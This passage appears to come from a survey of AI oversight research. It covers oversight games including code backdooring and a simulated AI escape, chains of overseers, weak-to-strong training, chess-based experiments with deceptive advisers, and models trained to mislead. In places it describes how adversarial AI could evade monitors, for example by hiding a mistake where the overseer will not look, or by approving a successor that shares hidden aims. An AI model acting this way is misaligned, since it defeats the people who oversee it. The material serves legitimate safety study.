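- Mafia is a party game of hidden roles. Five villagers, who act as overseers, try to work out which player is the Mafia member before it eliminates too many of them. Ratings rose with general ability in both roles, but faster for the villagers.
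- In Debate, which ran for three rounds, the overseer's rating rose with ability and the debaters' stayed flat. This held for questions about common misconceptions and for two other question sets, but on a fourth set both lines were mostly flat.
- In Backdoor Code, the adversary adds hidden behaviour to a program and the overseer has to judge whether the program contains any. The adversary's rating rose steeply, while the overseer's hardly changed.
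- Wargames is a role-play in which an AI at a fictional company tries to escape and a monitor tries to prevent it. A third model narrates five months of events and decides whether the escape succeeded. The monitor's rating rose with ability and the escaping AI's stayed roughly constant.

The games suggest that an oversight procedure should give the overseer an initial advantage, and that extra ability should help the overseer more than the adversary. Debate does well on the second criterion and Backdoor Code does badly.

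Some of these patterns may reflect the specific games more than oversight in general. In Backdoor Code, stronger adversaries were better at producing programs that worked as intended, but once they had a working program, they were no better at getting it past the overseer. The steep line therefore measures programming skill more than deception. In Wargames, the narrator was Gemini 2.0 Flash, and there was no ground truth other than its verdict. It often reused material, and one invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of transcripts as the person the AI was trying to manipulate. Stronger models may not have escaped more often than weaker ones because the narrator told similar stories regardless of which model was playing.

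### Multiplying the links

A chain succeeds only if every link does. If the links are independent, the chance for the chain is the product of the separate chances:

chance that the chain holds = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here n is the number of links, and the intermediate models are evenly spaced in general ability. Two quantities describe the problem. The general gap is the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final system. The domain gap is the difference between their ratings at the game, with the final system as the adversary.

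With a general gap of 400 and slopes of 1 for both roles, a domain gap of 0 means the first overseer has an even chance against the final system, so a single link succeeds half the time. It also means the game favours overseers, because an adversary no more capable than the first overseer would have a rating 400 points lower than the overseer's.

Now suppose one model sits halfway between the first overseer and the final system, 200 points of general ability above the first overseer. Its adversary rating is 200 points below the first overseer's overseer rating, so the first overseer wins with probability 76.0%. The halfway model then oversees the final system. Its overseer rating is 200 points above the first overseer's, and so 200 points above the final system's adversary rating, which again gives 76.0%. The chain holds if both overseers win, which has probability 0.760 × 0.760, or 57.7%.

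| Links | Overseer's advantage in each link, in points | Chance that each link holds | Chance that the chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 360 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Two links are best, and ten are much worse than one. Shortening the links makes each one safer only up to a limit, because an overseer facing an adversary of equal ability has an advantage of just 400 points and so wins 91% of the time. Once the links are close to that limit, adding another makes the others hardly any safer and introduces its own chance of failure of at least 9%.

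The result depends on the game already favouring overseers, because a chain can extend their advantage but can't create one. If the slopes and the general gap stay the same but the domain gap is also 400, players of equal ability are evenly matched, and a single link succeeds only 9.1% of the time. With two links, each succeeds 24.0% of the time, but the whole chain succeeds only 5.8% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that a single link is always best when the slopes are 1 and the two gaps are equal, and their numerical results show the same wherever the adversary has the advantage at equal ability. Where overseers have an overwhelming advantage, the formula Engels and colleagues give for the best number of links works out to one link for about every 174 points of general ability.

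For the four real games, they extended the fitted lines, chose the best number of links for each, and calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points above the first overseer. The chance was 9.4% in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. The chances were lower for stronger systems.

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure, but an overseer who guesses at random is right in half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 100, 51.7% is about 3.

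All four figures also rest on extrapolation. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points, short of the 400 that the figures assume. In Backdoor Code, the strongest adversaries did no better than about 50% against the weakest overseers, so the 10.0% must come from extending the adversary's steep line past every model that played. Engels and colleagues also assumed that neither line reaches a ceiling, although their own account of how skill grows includes ceilings. The true chances of successful oversight are higher if adversaries level off first and lower if overseers do.

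The figures are better evidence about method than about future systems. They show how much the outcome depends on the slopes, which researchers can measure on existing models, and that a chain can be likely to fail even when oversight works at single links.

### Chains that researchers have run

Engels and colleagues tested only single links and calculated how full chains would perform. Other researchers have run full chains, but in weak-to-strong training, where the weaker model supplies training signals and there is no adversary. In their method, which they call bootstrapping, a small model labels examples, and a larger model trains on those labels and then labels examples for a still larger model.

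Burns and colleagues tried such a chain on chess puzzles, with two models of intermediate size between the first supervisor and the final student. When the first supervisor trained the student directly, accuracy flattened out as students grew. With the intermediate models, accuracy kept rising, and the largest students gained most. In preliminary experiments, the gains were small on the language-classification datasets, and there were none on predicting which ChatGPT replies people preferred.

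They attribute the contrast to how recovery changed with the size of the gap. On chess, recovery fell as the gap widened, so several short steps could beat one long step. On the other two tasks, recovery held steady or rose with the gap, so short steps could add little. They conclude that simple bootstrapping won't be enough to align models much more capable than their supervisors.

Later studies report mixed results. By 2025, short chains had become a standard baseline. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), for example, uses one with a single intermediate model. Two studies from 2026 used longer chains that went up to a model with 14 billion parameters.

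Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, returned to chess puzzles, starting with a 0.6-billion-parameter model that solved only 6.9% of them. They also tried filtering each teacher's labels with a small network, which used the teacher's internal activations to estimate whether each label was correct and kept those it rated most reliable.

In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 0.5 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics, using an answer key, until it solved 39.8% of the test problems. They then passed its skill up through larger models. Each larger model, as the student, wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for each piece of text to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did. A second version rewarded the student only for what the teacher had gained from its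 own training with the answer key.

The table gives the percentage of test problems that the final model solved, both after learning directly from the smallest teacher and after learning through the chain.

| Experiment | Direct | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles, unfiltered labels (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | 38.1 | 39.1 |
| Chess puzzles, filtered labels (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | 44.1 | 48.2 |
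| Mathematics, first method (Bao and colleagues) | 77.7 | 76.8 |
| Mathematics, second method (Bao and colleagues) | 79.9 | 79.4 |

Without the filter, the chess chain hardly beat direct training. With it, the gain was four points, and the chained model did better than one trained on the puzzles' correct answers, which scored 40.0%. That comparison makes the weak teachers look better than they were. In a single-step experiment, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filter's choice of puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones. The largest student scored 43.6%, against 44.1% with the teacher's moves, so most of the improvement came from which puzzles the filter chose. The filter also has to learn from puzzles with known answers, so the chain had access to some correct answers along the way.

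In mathematics, all eight chains that Bao and colleagues ran scored below direct training, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones. The differences range from 0.5 to 2.7 points on a test of about 6,300 problems, and each configuration was run only once, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. The eight results also aren't independent, because the chains share stages. Still, nothing in the data suggests the intermediate models helped.

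In one comparison by Bao and colleagues, the chain's model of 1.5 billion parameters solved 53.0% of problems, while the small expert that had taught it solved 39.8%. But when each taught a model of 3 billion parameters, the small expert's student did better. In a separate test, a partly trained teacher of 3 billion parameters scored 66.0% and a fully trained one of 1.5 billion scored 63.6%, but the larger teacher's student reached 73.8% and the smaller teacher's student 77.5%. Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage may lose some of what the original expert learned. These results are about teaching, not catching an adversary, but they show that a more capable model can be a worse supervisor for the next one. That complicates the calculation by Engels and colleagues, which derives an overseer's skill from its general ability.

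### The inductive argument

Supporters of chains often argue as in a proof by induction. They say people can check present models well enough to make one of them trustworthy. That model can then check a slightly stronger successor and make it trustworthy too, and the step can be repeated to reach any desired level of capability. Some add that a successor is weaker than its overseer for most of its training, so the overseer can instil good values before the successor overtakes it.

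A chain of overseers works like a proof by induction, except that each step only usually holds. If each link holds with probability 99%, a chain of 20 holds with probability 82%, and a chain of 69 is slightly more likely to fail than to hold. Engels and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a developer who must run a whole chain repeatedly, where one failure means permanent loss of control. They define the half-life of control as the time after which the developer is as likely to have lost control as to have kept it. If each run has a 1% chance of failure, the half-life is 69 runs.

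The step is also weaker than it looks, because winning an oversight game doesn't make the loser trustworthy. Voting out the Mafia player, for example, doesn't turn it into a reliable villager. The product formula nevertheless uses each checked system as the overseer of the next, on the assumption that it does its best in that role. In the experiments, models did so because their instructions told them which side to play. A developer who catches a real model misbehaving still has to correct it, and the correction may remove only the behaviour that the overseer can see.

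The same caution applies to the overseer. A model that has never lost a game has stopped every attempt its opponents made, but it may have aims of its own that it had no chance to pursue in the games. If such a model became an overseer, it could approve a successor that shared its aims, and the successor could do the same in turn. The formula correctly counts this as failure from the first bad link onward, but the developer would see a row of approvals, as in a chain that worked.

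Errors can also pass between links in less dramatic ways. The product formula treats links as independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could raise or lower the chain's success rate. With two links at 76.0% each, the chain holds 57.7% of the time if failures are independent, 51.9% if they never coincide and 76.0% if they always do. So if the figures for the separate links are right, the chain holds more often when failures overlap.

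But the figures for the separate links may be too high. An experimenter measures a link using an overseer that works properly, whereas in a real chain the overseer is the product of the link below. The new overseer may have flaws which that link missed, and it may be unable to recognise the same flaws in its successor.

Training experiments give some reason to expect this. Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, apparently because it was learning the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding it requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports a similar drift over longer training, with students' accuracy approaching that of a very small teacher. Bao and colleagues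 found that wherever a student's accuracy fell late in training, the reward from its teacher kept rising, so an overseer relying on that reward would have seen steady improvement. They warn that a chain may amplify the effects of a teacher's defects even when accuracy improves at first.

Short steps may also have a drawback. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes weak-to-strong gains to complementary knowledge, which could let a student that starts at 60% learn from a teacher at 70% and reach 75%. If that explanation is right, two neighbouring models from one family, with similar training data, can learn less from each other than two models with different strengths. A developer who keeps the steps small by using close relatives may then lose part of the benefit of a second model.

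Another assumption is that the steps between models stay small. An experimenter can pick models at convenient intervals, but a developer has to work with whatever the next round of training produces. Whether successive models are equally far apart also depends partly on the scale. If an ability doubles with each model, the steps grow on a linear scale but stay equal on a logarithmic one, and it isn't clear which scale tracks the difficulty of oversight. Elo ratings don't settle this, because equal steps in Chatbot Arena scores reflect equal steps in people's preferences between replies, not in the difficulty of oversight.

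Finally, there is no stronger model to score the top link. In a chain of five models, an experimenter can use the fifth to score the first three links, but not the link between the fourth and the fifth, which is the one a frontier developer relies on. The experimenter can check whether success rates hold steady or decline over the lower links and assume that the trend continues. A stronger model could eventually score the top link, but only after the developer had already relied on that link.

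Researchers could at least test the product formula on models well below the frontier. They would measure each link's success rate separately against an adversary, then run the whole chain, letting each model that passes oversee the next, and compare the final success rate with the product of the separate rates. This test needs both adversaries and complete chains, and experiments so far have had only one or the other.

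### Which differences a chain narrows

A chain of overseers mainly helps by reducing the capability gap. Sandwiching experiments have small gaps, while overseeing a superhuman system directly would involve a large one. With a chain, a developer would face a small gap at each link, as in the experiments. The remaining difference is that the upper links of a real chain, unlike the experiments, would be beyond what people can check.

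A chain experiment comes closer to overseeing a superhuman system that might mislead its overseers only when the experimenter tells the stronger model to act as an adversary, as Engels and colleagues did. They consider it more realistic to fine-tune models to behave adversarially, but they couldn't do so because many of their models were proprietary. The bootstrapping experiments had no adversary.

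On the kind of gap, a chain adds nothing to what other experiments without people already achieve.

Researchers still need an answer key to score the links, and the bootstrapping experiments used known answers for more than scoring. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used them to train their filter, and Bao and colleagues needed them to identify the best version of each model to pass on.

The overseer and the answer key are more likely to share errors when both come from the same bootstrapping chain. Each model in the chain learns from the one below it, so a stronger model used as the answer key may have inherited the mistakes it is used to detect.

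The difference between practised and unfamiliar tasks also remains a problem. The filter used by Uzunoğlu and colleagues worked on new sets of questions of a familiar kind but got worse on a different kind of task, such as when it was moved from multiple-choice questions to chess. An overseer high up a real chain would face such changes without labelled examples to retrain on.

A chain also does not make a test harder to recognise. The instructions for Mafia opened by welcoming the models to a simulation of the game, which revealed to every player from the start that nothing real depended on the result.

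## Chess engines, proof-writing models and other systems already stronger than people

A chain of overseers splits a wide capability gap into narrow ones, but researchers can also study a wide gap directly by choosing a task on which AI systems already beat everyone. Chess is the clearest example. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and chess programs, known as engines, have kept improving since.

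1. The experimenter chooses an overseer, who may be a person or a weaker engine, and an opponent for the overseer to play.
2. One or more stronger engines advise the overseer. The experimenter may have set some of them up to give bad advice.
3. The overseer decides which advice to follow without learning whether it is good.
4. The result of the game shows how well the overseer decided.

Chess engines are stronger than the best human players, so experimenters can study oversight across a capability gap without hiding an article from the overseer or imposing a time limit. They can widen or narrow the gap by choosing a different engine. The rules of chess determine who won, however strong the engine becomes, so the experiment doesn't need an expert to supply the answer key.

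Top grandmasters have Elo ratings of 2,700 to 2,800, and the best engines are around 3,500. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points below the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10²), or about 1%, which could mean two draws and 98 losses in 100 games. Engines and people mostly earn their ratings in separate competitions, so the 800-point gap is only approximate. For comparison, the widest gap between any two models in the study by Engels and colleagues was 274 points, which gives the weaker side an expected score of 17%.

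A drawback of using the game result as an answer key is that it scores dozens of decisions at once. To score a single move, an experimenter usually has to evaluate it with a strong engine. The answer key is then again a stronger model, which may share the adviser's errors. Endgames with at most six pieces are an exception, because databases list the outcome of correct play from every such position.

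### Cotra's objection to AlphaGo Zero

Cotra excluded AlphaGo Zero when she proposed sandwiching, although she agreed that it was superhuman at Go in a very strong sense, since top players probably couldn't even recognise some of its moves as good. She wanted tasks in which two problems were open: outer alignment, which means finding a training signal that captures what people want, and inner alignment, which means ensuring that the trained system really pursues the goal that signal expresses. Go doesn't pose the first problem, because with enough training its wins and losses can bring out everything the system is capable of, though the second might still arise at some scale. Her rule of thumb was that a project that uses no human feedback probably doesn't count.

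In a comment on Cotra's post, Abram Demski argued that her term "narrowly superhuman" fitted AlphaGo Zero better than her own example, GPT-3. GPT-3 arguably had more knowledge than the average person about many subjects, so its advantage was broad. It interested Cotra because it might have knowledge that its answers left out, whereas AlphaGo Zero had knowledge only of Go and already used it. Cotra accepted that her wording was awkward and restated her aim as using some group of people to align a model at a task where the model is better than they are.

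Her objection applies more strongly to training an engine than to testing its overseers. An experimenter can withhold the game's result from the overseer until the end and use it only for scoring, so the overseer has to judge an engine's advice without that precise signal. Part of the objection still holds. A chess player wants to win and doesn't have to explain that to anyone, so the experiment can't test whether overseers can convey complicated wishes to a stronger system. Steiner had found the same gap in sandwiching experiments run only with models.

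### The chess-oracle proposal

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can affect the world only by sending messages. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes building narrow oracles that give chess advice. Before the game, a random draw assigns the player an adviser trained either to help them win or to make them lose. The player knows the odds of the draw but not which adviser they got.

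The proposal begins with AI systems in all four roles (player, opponent and the two advisers), because training takes millions of games. People could take over as players later. Before each move the adviser sends a message, which might contain one suggested move, several, or moves with reasons. Miller and colleagues add some controls:

- The player and the opponent should be equally strong without advice, so that any advantage must come from the adviser. The experimenter can adjust their computing power until they are.
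- The opponent should train separately and never learn that advisers exist. People would first ask a powerful oracle about things like medicine, where no opponent is preparing for its answers.
- The player commits to a move before hearing the advice, and may then only keep that move or switch to one that the adviser suggested. This reveals whether the advice changed anything.

The experiment would measure the minimum probability that an adviser is friendly at which the player is better off listening to it. A threshold of 40% would be worse for oversight than one of 20%, since players would ignore every adviser below the threshold.

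Simple arithmetic gives the threshold for a player who can't judge the advice at all. Suppose friendly advice adds 20 points to the player's percentage chance of winning and opposed advice takes away 50. If the player believes with probability p that the adviser is friendly, following the advice changes the chance of winning by

20p − 50(1 − p) = 70p − 50 points

Following the advice gains points on average only when p is above 50/70, or about 71%. At 60% confidence it loses an average of 8 points, and at 80% it gains 6.

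Measurements of engine help give an idea of realistic values. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) covers players who secretly take a few well-chosen moves from an engine. Without help, White scores an average of 0.51, counting a draw as half a win. The last column below adds the pessimistic assumption that following an opposed adviser always loses the game, a drop of all 51 points.

| Engine moves per game | Average score | Gain in points | Confidence needed to follow the adviser |
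|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 16 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 26 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 34 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 40 | 56% |

The more a friendly adviser can help, the less certain the player has to be that the adviser is friendly before following its advice. Chess also limits the damage from bad advice, since a player can't lose more than the game. If bad advice could do 99 times as much harm as good advice does good, the player would need to be 99% confident that the advice was good, and a harmful plan from a superhuman system might do even more harm than that.

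To go from 50% to 71% confidence that an adviser is friendly, a player needs evidence that is 2.5 times as likely to come from a friendly adviser as from an opposed one. An opposed adviser can withhold such evidence by giving sound advice for a while, because its early messages then look just like a friendly adviser's. Miller and colleagues point out that this is risky for the opposed adviser, since the good moves may leave the player with a position strong enough to win without further help. The opposed adviser has to find moves that look good but turn out badly a few moves later, which requires knowing how people see the board. Friendly advisers have a related difficulty, because the best move sometimes looks strange or weak to a person.

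Researchers would learn nothing from some positions. A player who is about to lose should follow any adviser, even one that is probably opposed, because bad advice can't make the result worse. Miller and colleagues suggest tracking the player's own estimate of the chance of winning, so that researchers can spot these cases. They also suggest a version of Go in which the player tries to maximise the final score, because the payoff can then almost always get worse. Their 2021 version includes another variant with no opponent, in which the player chooses the input of a mathematical function and receives its output as payment.

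### Deception Chess

A LessWrong user called Zane tried a related test with people as the advisers, following an idea from the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Three stronger players advise a weak player against an opponent who would normally win, but two of the advisers are secretly trying to make the weak player lose. *Deception Chess* (2023) describes the first game. In that game and the second, the opponent was a chess program set to a modest strength, and the players and advisers talked over Discord.

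| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Rated about 800 to 900 | New to chess |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, perhaps 1,200 to 1,300 | Komodo 10, officially 1,400 but probably weaker |
| Advisers | Rated about 1,500 to 1,600 | Rated about 1,900 on Chess.com |
| Result | The player won | The player lost |
| Player's verdict on the advisers | 70% confident that one of the liars was honest | Sure that one liar was lying, and 90% confident about the other |

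Alex won despite trusting the wrong adviser, while Max lost despite identifying both liars (he had thought there was only one until Zane told him otherwise). An experimenter who scored only the results would call Alex's game a success for oversight, and one who scored only the players' suspicions would choose Max's.

Alex had decided to judge the moves instead of the advisers. He treated agreement among all three as a strong signal and avoided risky positions even when they were recommended. He said he could tell he was playing better than he would have alone, because recognising a good move was much easier for him than finding one. His caution also made him turn down good advice. Near the end, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended a pawn sacrifice that would have led to a simple win, but Alex found it too suspicious to play.

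Still, the win isn't strong evidence that Alex could see through the deception. A liar called Aphyer gave mostly sound advice to build trust and planned to betray Alex later, but the program collapsed before he got the chance. He also helped Alex by mistake. He thought an active queen move was best, so he talked Alex out of it by inventing a danger that the queen might get trapped. Engine analysis after the game showed that the danger was real. Zane had recommended the queen move in good faith. Advisers at this level sometimes gave bad advice when they were honest and good advice when they were lying, which would happen far less often with a real engine.

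In the second game, Max was too inexperienced to follow lines of play more than a move or two deep, so the advisers had to argue from general principles. This made it harder for Conor, the honest adviser, to defend his suggestions. At the decisive moment a liar told Max to capture a rook. Conor insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but time was running short and Max took the rook. One commenter concluded that debate fails once the ability gap is too wide, because both sides can always appeal to general rules and only the details of the position show who is right. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate works best at a moderate gap.

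Max had also misread chess notation early in the game and played moves that nobody intended. Zane listed this as a flaw in the experiment, but commenters disagreed about it. One argued that confusion about the rules and lack of time are part of the real problem, because people who ask AI systems for help with alignment will also make basic errors, and a good adviser should anticipate them. Another commenter, Bezzi, conceded the point about time but not the one about notation, since a player who keeps misreading moves would lose even with three honest advisers. Bezzi added that nobody would give a hard programming task to a grandmother who had never written any code. The first commenter replied that people today may understand the skills needed to align a superintelligence about as well as that grandmother understands programming. Zane sided with Bezzi, arguing that people working on alignment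 will at least know what they are trying to achieve.

An experimenter could largely settle this by having the same players also play games with three honest advisers. Their score in those games would show how much confusion lowers their results, and the further drop when two advisers lie would show how much deception lowers them. An experimenter would need about 90 decisive games in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between scores of 50% and 70%. At two and a half hours a game, the two conditions would take 450 hours. Zane never organised more than two games. A commenter has since suggested automating the experiment, with language models in all five roles and chess engines of different strengths to consult.

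### Choosing between engines

Another LessWrong contributor proposed starting with a simpler test, without deception, of how well a person can tell a stronger engine from a weaker one when both play their best. The player would first play games with advice from an engine of their own strength, to set a baseline rating for the pair, and then repeat this with a series of stronger engines, each about 300 points above the last. Finally, they would get advice from two engines without knowing which was stronger. In the most restricted version, they would see only each engine's top move and its evaluation. In a looser version they could also examine each engine's predicted lines of play, and in the loosest they could make the engines play each other.

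Players who can tell the engines apart should do nearly as well as they did with the better engine alone, while players who are guessing should score halfway between their results with the two engines, or closer to their result with the worse engine.

How hard it is to tell which engine is stronger depends on how chess games are decided. If each of 30 moves is a small contest with some luck in it, the luck averages out over the game, and a 300-point advantage over a whole game corresponds to about 300/√30, or 55 points, on a single move. The stronger engine would suggest the better move only 58% of the time, so a person looking at one position could hardly distinguish the two. If games are instead decided by rare blunders, the engines mostly agree and their few disagreements are highly informative. The proposal also suggests that people might side with the worse engine because its moves are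 more like those they would have chosen. Its author didn't plan to run the experiment, doubting that the result would change anyone's mind about AI risk.

Researchers have used a similar arrangement with engines in every role. Maia, a network that plays like a person rated 1,900, teams up with the stronger engine Leela against a third engine, Stockfish. The team plays any move that Maia and Leela agree on, and a manager program chooses when they disagree. If the manager took the overseer's place, an experimenter could run thousands of games and vary the manager's chess ability.

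*AI debate* (2023), a small test with readers, suggests that the choice can be hard. It presented a debate between two invented AIs, each defending a different move. All three readers who gave their choice picked the weaker move, including one rated 2,100. The two moves were close in quality, so this is weak evidence about the readers. In another position, a reader rated about 1,450 could question both AIs. He became 75% confident in the deceptive one and played its move. According to an engine, the right move would have left him the equivalent of two pawns ahead, and his move left him two pawns behind. He asked the honest AI many questions, but none about the two points on which the deceptive one was bluffing. The AIs answered only what he asked and could not rebut each other, so the truth about those points never came up.

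People can also err by ignoring good advice. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice Evidence from Chess Players* reports an experiment run alongside tournaments in Lebanon in 2023. Players judged which side was ahead in 20 positions and by how much, then saw an adviser's evaluation and could revise their own. They stuck to their first judgment so often that they missed much of the benefit of the advice, and the weaker players lost the most. A measure of oversight therefore has to count rejected good advice as well as accepted bad advice, because otherwise an overseer who rejected all advice would get a perfect score.

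### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Cotra did see one use for a system like AlphaGo Zero. Researchers could build tools that let professional players learn new ideas from it, then apply the same tools to a system in a less tidy field, such as one that picks stocks. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried something similar with AlphaZero, a network that learned chess by playing against itself. Their results are evidence on whether teaching could close the gap between people and a superhuman system.

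The researchers looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's network, representing each one as a direction in the numbers the network computes for a position. They kept only concepts that contained something absent from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. For each concept, they collected chess positions that illustrate it, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2,700 and 2,800, first solved a set of these puzzles unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these counts:

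| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreated. The pawn move weakened the black king's cover, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster had chosen the natural developing move instead, and called AlphaZero's idea clever after seeing the calculations.

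The combined rise from 25% to 46% is encouraging, but teaching may not explain all of it. Nearly half the gain came from the grandmaster who started at zero and could only improve. All four grandmasters received the teaching, so there is no control group to show how much practice alone would have helped, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the study measures how well the grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero. Some of them mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played another.

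Even if all the gain is real, it comes from the part of the gap between engines and people that was easiest to teach. Schut and colleagues filtered out concepts that another AI system couldn't learn, and deliberately set aside the strength that a chess system gets from calculating far more positions than a person can. Their pupils were also among the best players in the world. A grandmaster can learn a new idea from AlphaZero and still be unable to check its calculations. Teaching can therefore probably reduce part of the gap but not the rest, and a club player would have much more trouble than a grandmaster with either part.

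### Formally checked mathematics

Formal mathematics allows the same kind of experiment with an answer key that is even harder to dispute. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. The kernel can check a proof that runs to thousands of lines and takes a route no mathematician has thought of, because checking the steps doesn't require understanding why the proof works. A prover (a model that writes such proofs) is useful in an experiment if it can settle statements that the overseer can't, even if it isn't better than mathematicians at everything.

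To test oversight, the experimenter has to hide the result of the proof assistant's kernel from the overseer, who would otherwise have nothing left to judge. A model could write an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, correct or subtly wrong, and the overseer would judge it with whatever help the procedure allows. The experimenter would then check that judgment against a formal proof kept hidden until the end.

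If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement holds, but if it rejects one, the statement may still be true, because only that attempt has failed. Suppose a prover proves 60 of 100 statements and an experimenter marks the other 40 as false in the answer key, when 15 of them are true. An overseer who judged every statement correctly would score 85%. To avoid this, the experimenter should count a statement as false only when the prover has formally proved its negation, and should leave out statements that the prover has neither proved nor disproved.

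Another weakness is in the translation from ordinary mathematics. The kernel checks the formal statement but can't check whether it says what its author meant. In Lean's standard mathematical library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero. A careless formal statement about a ratio may therefore be provable because of the case where the denominator is zero, which has no bearing on the claim the mathematician had in mind. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Experimenters could study this judgement as an oversight task of its own by planting known mistranslations.

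### Closed rules and the seven differences

Experiments on these systems remove one of the seven differences, the small gap within the human range, as long as they stay inside the system's domain. They also reduce the difference in the kind of gap, since an overseer who has been taught some of an engine's ideas still can't check its calculations. Errors shared by the overseer and the answer key aren't a problem when the key is a checkmate or the result from a proof checker's kernel, because neither comes from a model trained on the overseer's data. Shared errors become a problem again when the experimenter uses a strong engine to score single moves.

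A pure chess engine can't recognise a test, because its input is a position, which doesn't show whether the game matters. This limit comes from how little the engine can represent, so it isn't evidence that more general systems can't recognise tests. A language model that writes proofs or chess commentary may well notice that it is in an experiment.

These experiments still have an answer key by design, and overseers still have the advantage of practice. They can practice on an endless supply of new chess positions, but learning when to trust a chess engine does not teach them when to trust medical advice.

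Ordinary chess engines don't try to mislead people. An experimenter can make an engine recommend bad moves, but choosing bad moves that people will find convincing is a separate skill. Games in which the engine starts without its queen are evidence that playing strength alone doesn't provide this skill. Stockfish is far stronger than any person, but LeelaQueenOdds, an engine designed to play with fewer pieces, does much better than Stockfish at that handicap. An adviser that is good at deceiving people would probably need special training too.

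Chess is also easier to oversee than most real work because advice is easy to check. Before the Deception Chess games, one participant suggested that a player with enough time could ask two disagreeing advisers to play the position out and see who wins. Another objected that this would be like carrying out both advisers' plans in the real world and watching what happened. Experimenters who want their results to apply outside chess have to stop players from testing advice this way, which is easy enough with a time limit.

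The rules of the game also confine the engine. Stockfish can only pick a legal move, whereas a more general system told to win might edit the file that stores the position. An overseer in chess therefore only has to judge whether a move is good. Richard Ngo observes in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI systems have solved several grand challenges, such as chess, with far less generality than people expected. An engine can be hundreds of rating points stronger than the world champion without having any goals outside the game, so experiments on engines can show how people cope with advice they can't understand, but not how they would cope with an adviser that has plans of its own.

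## Building a model that misleads on purpose

An overseer who can judge the advice of an ordinary chess engine or a helpful assistant may fail against a system that chooses which false claims to make. Suppose an overseer has time to check 8 of the 20 steps in an argument. If a mistake falls on a random step, the overseer finds it 40% of the time. If the system can predict which steps the overseer will check, it can put the mistake in one of the other 12, and the overseer will never find it. An experiment with only accidental mistakes would measure a 40% success rate for a procedure that always fails against such a system.

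Biologists can't freely study diseases in people, so they work on fruit flies, yeast or mice, which breed quickly and share many mechanisms with humans. They call these species model organisms, and they sometimes breed animals to have the disease in question. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and several colleagues proposed doing the same for misaligned AI. A misleading model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive its overseer in a known way, so they can check whether the overseer finds the deception. The method has the same weakness as in biology, where a drug that cures mice may do nothing for people if the disease works differently in the two species.

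Researchers have three main ways of getting a model to mislead. The easiest is to instruct it to, though strictly speaking this produces only a stand-in for a model organism, because the model itself is unchanged.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Likeness to misleading that arises unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A prompt that assigns a wrong answer | An argument for that answer, for as long as the prompt is there | Weak, since the model may treat the task as fiction |
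| Reward for approval | Questions, and an overseer's verdicts on the model's answers | Whatever kind of answer the overseer tends to accept | Closest, though researchers can't choose what the model learns |
| Training on examples | Conversations or documents that show the unwanted behaviour | A lasting habit that the researchers picked | Partial, since the habit is narrow and has a known cause |

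### Instruction

Debate and consultancy experiments mostly rely on instructing a model to defend a wrong answer. Experimenters can do this whenever they need to, and they know exactly which answers are wrong, but the arguments may be poor. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own beliefs. This result is encouraging for debate, but it is also a reason to distrust experiments with instructed models, which have had little practice arguing for falsehoods.

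### Rewarding a model for the overseer's approval

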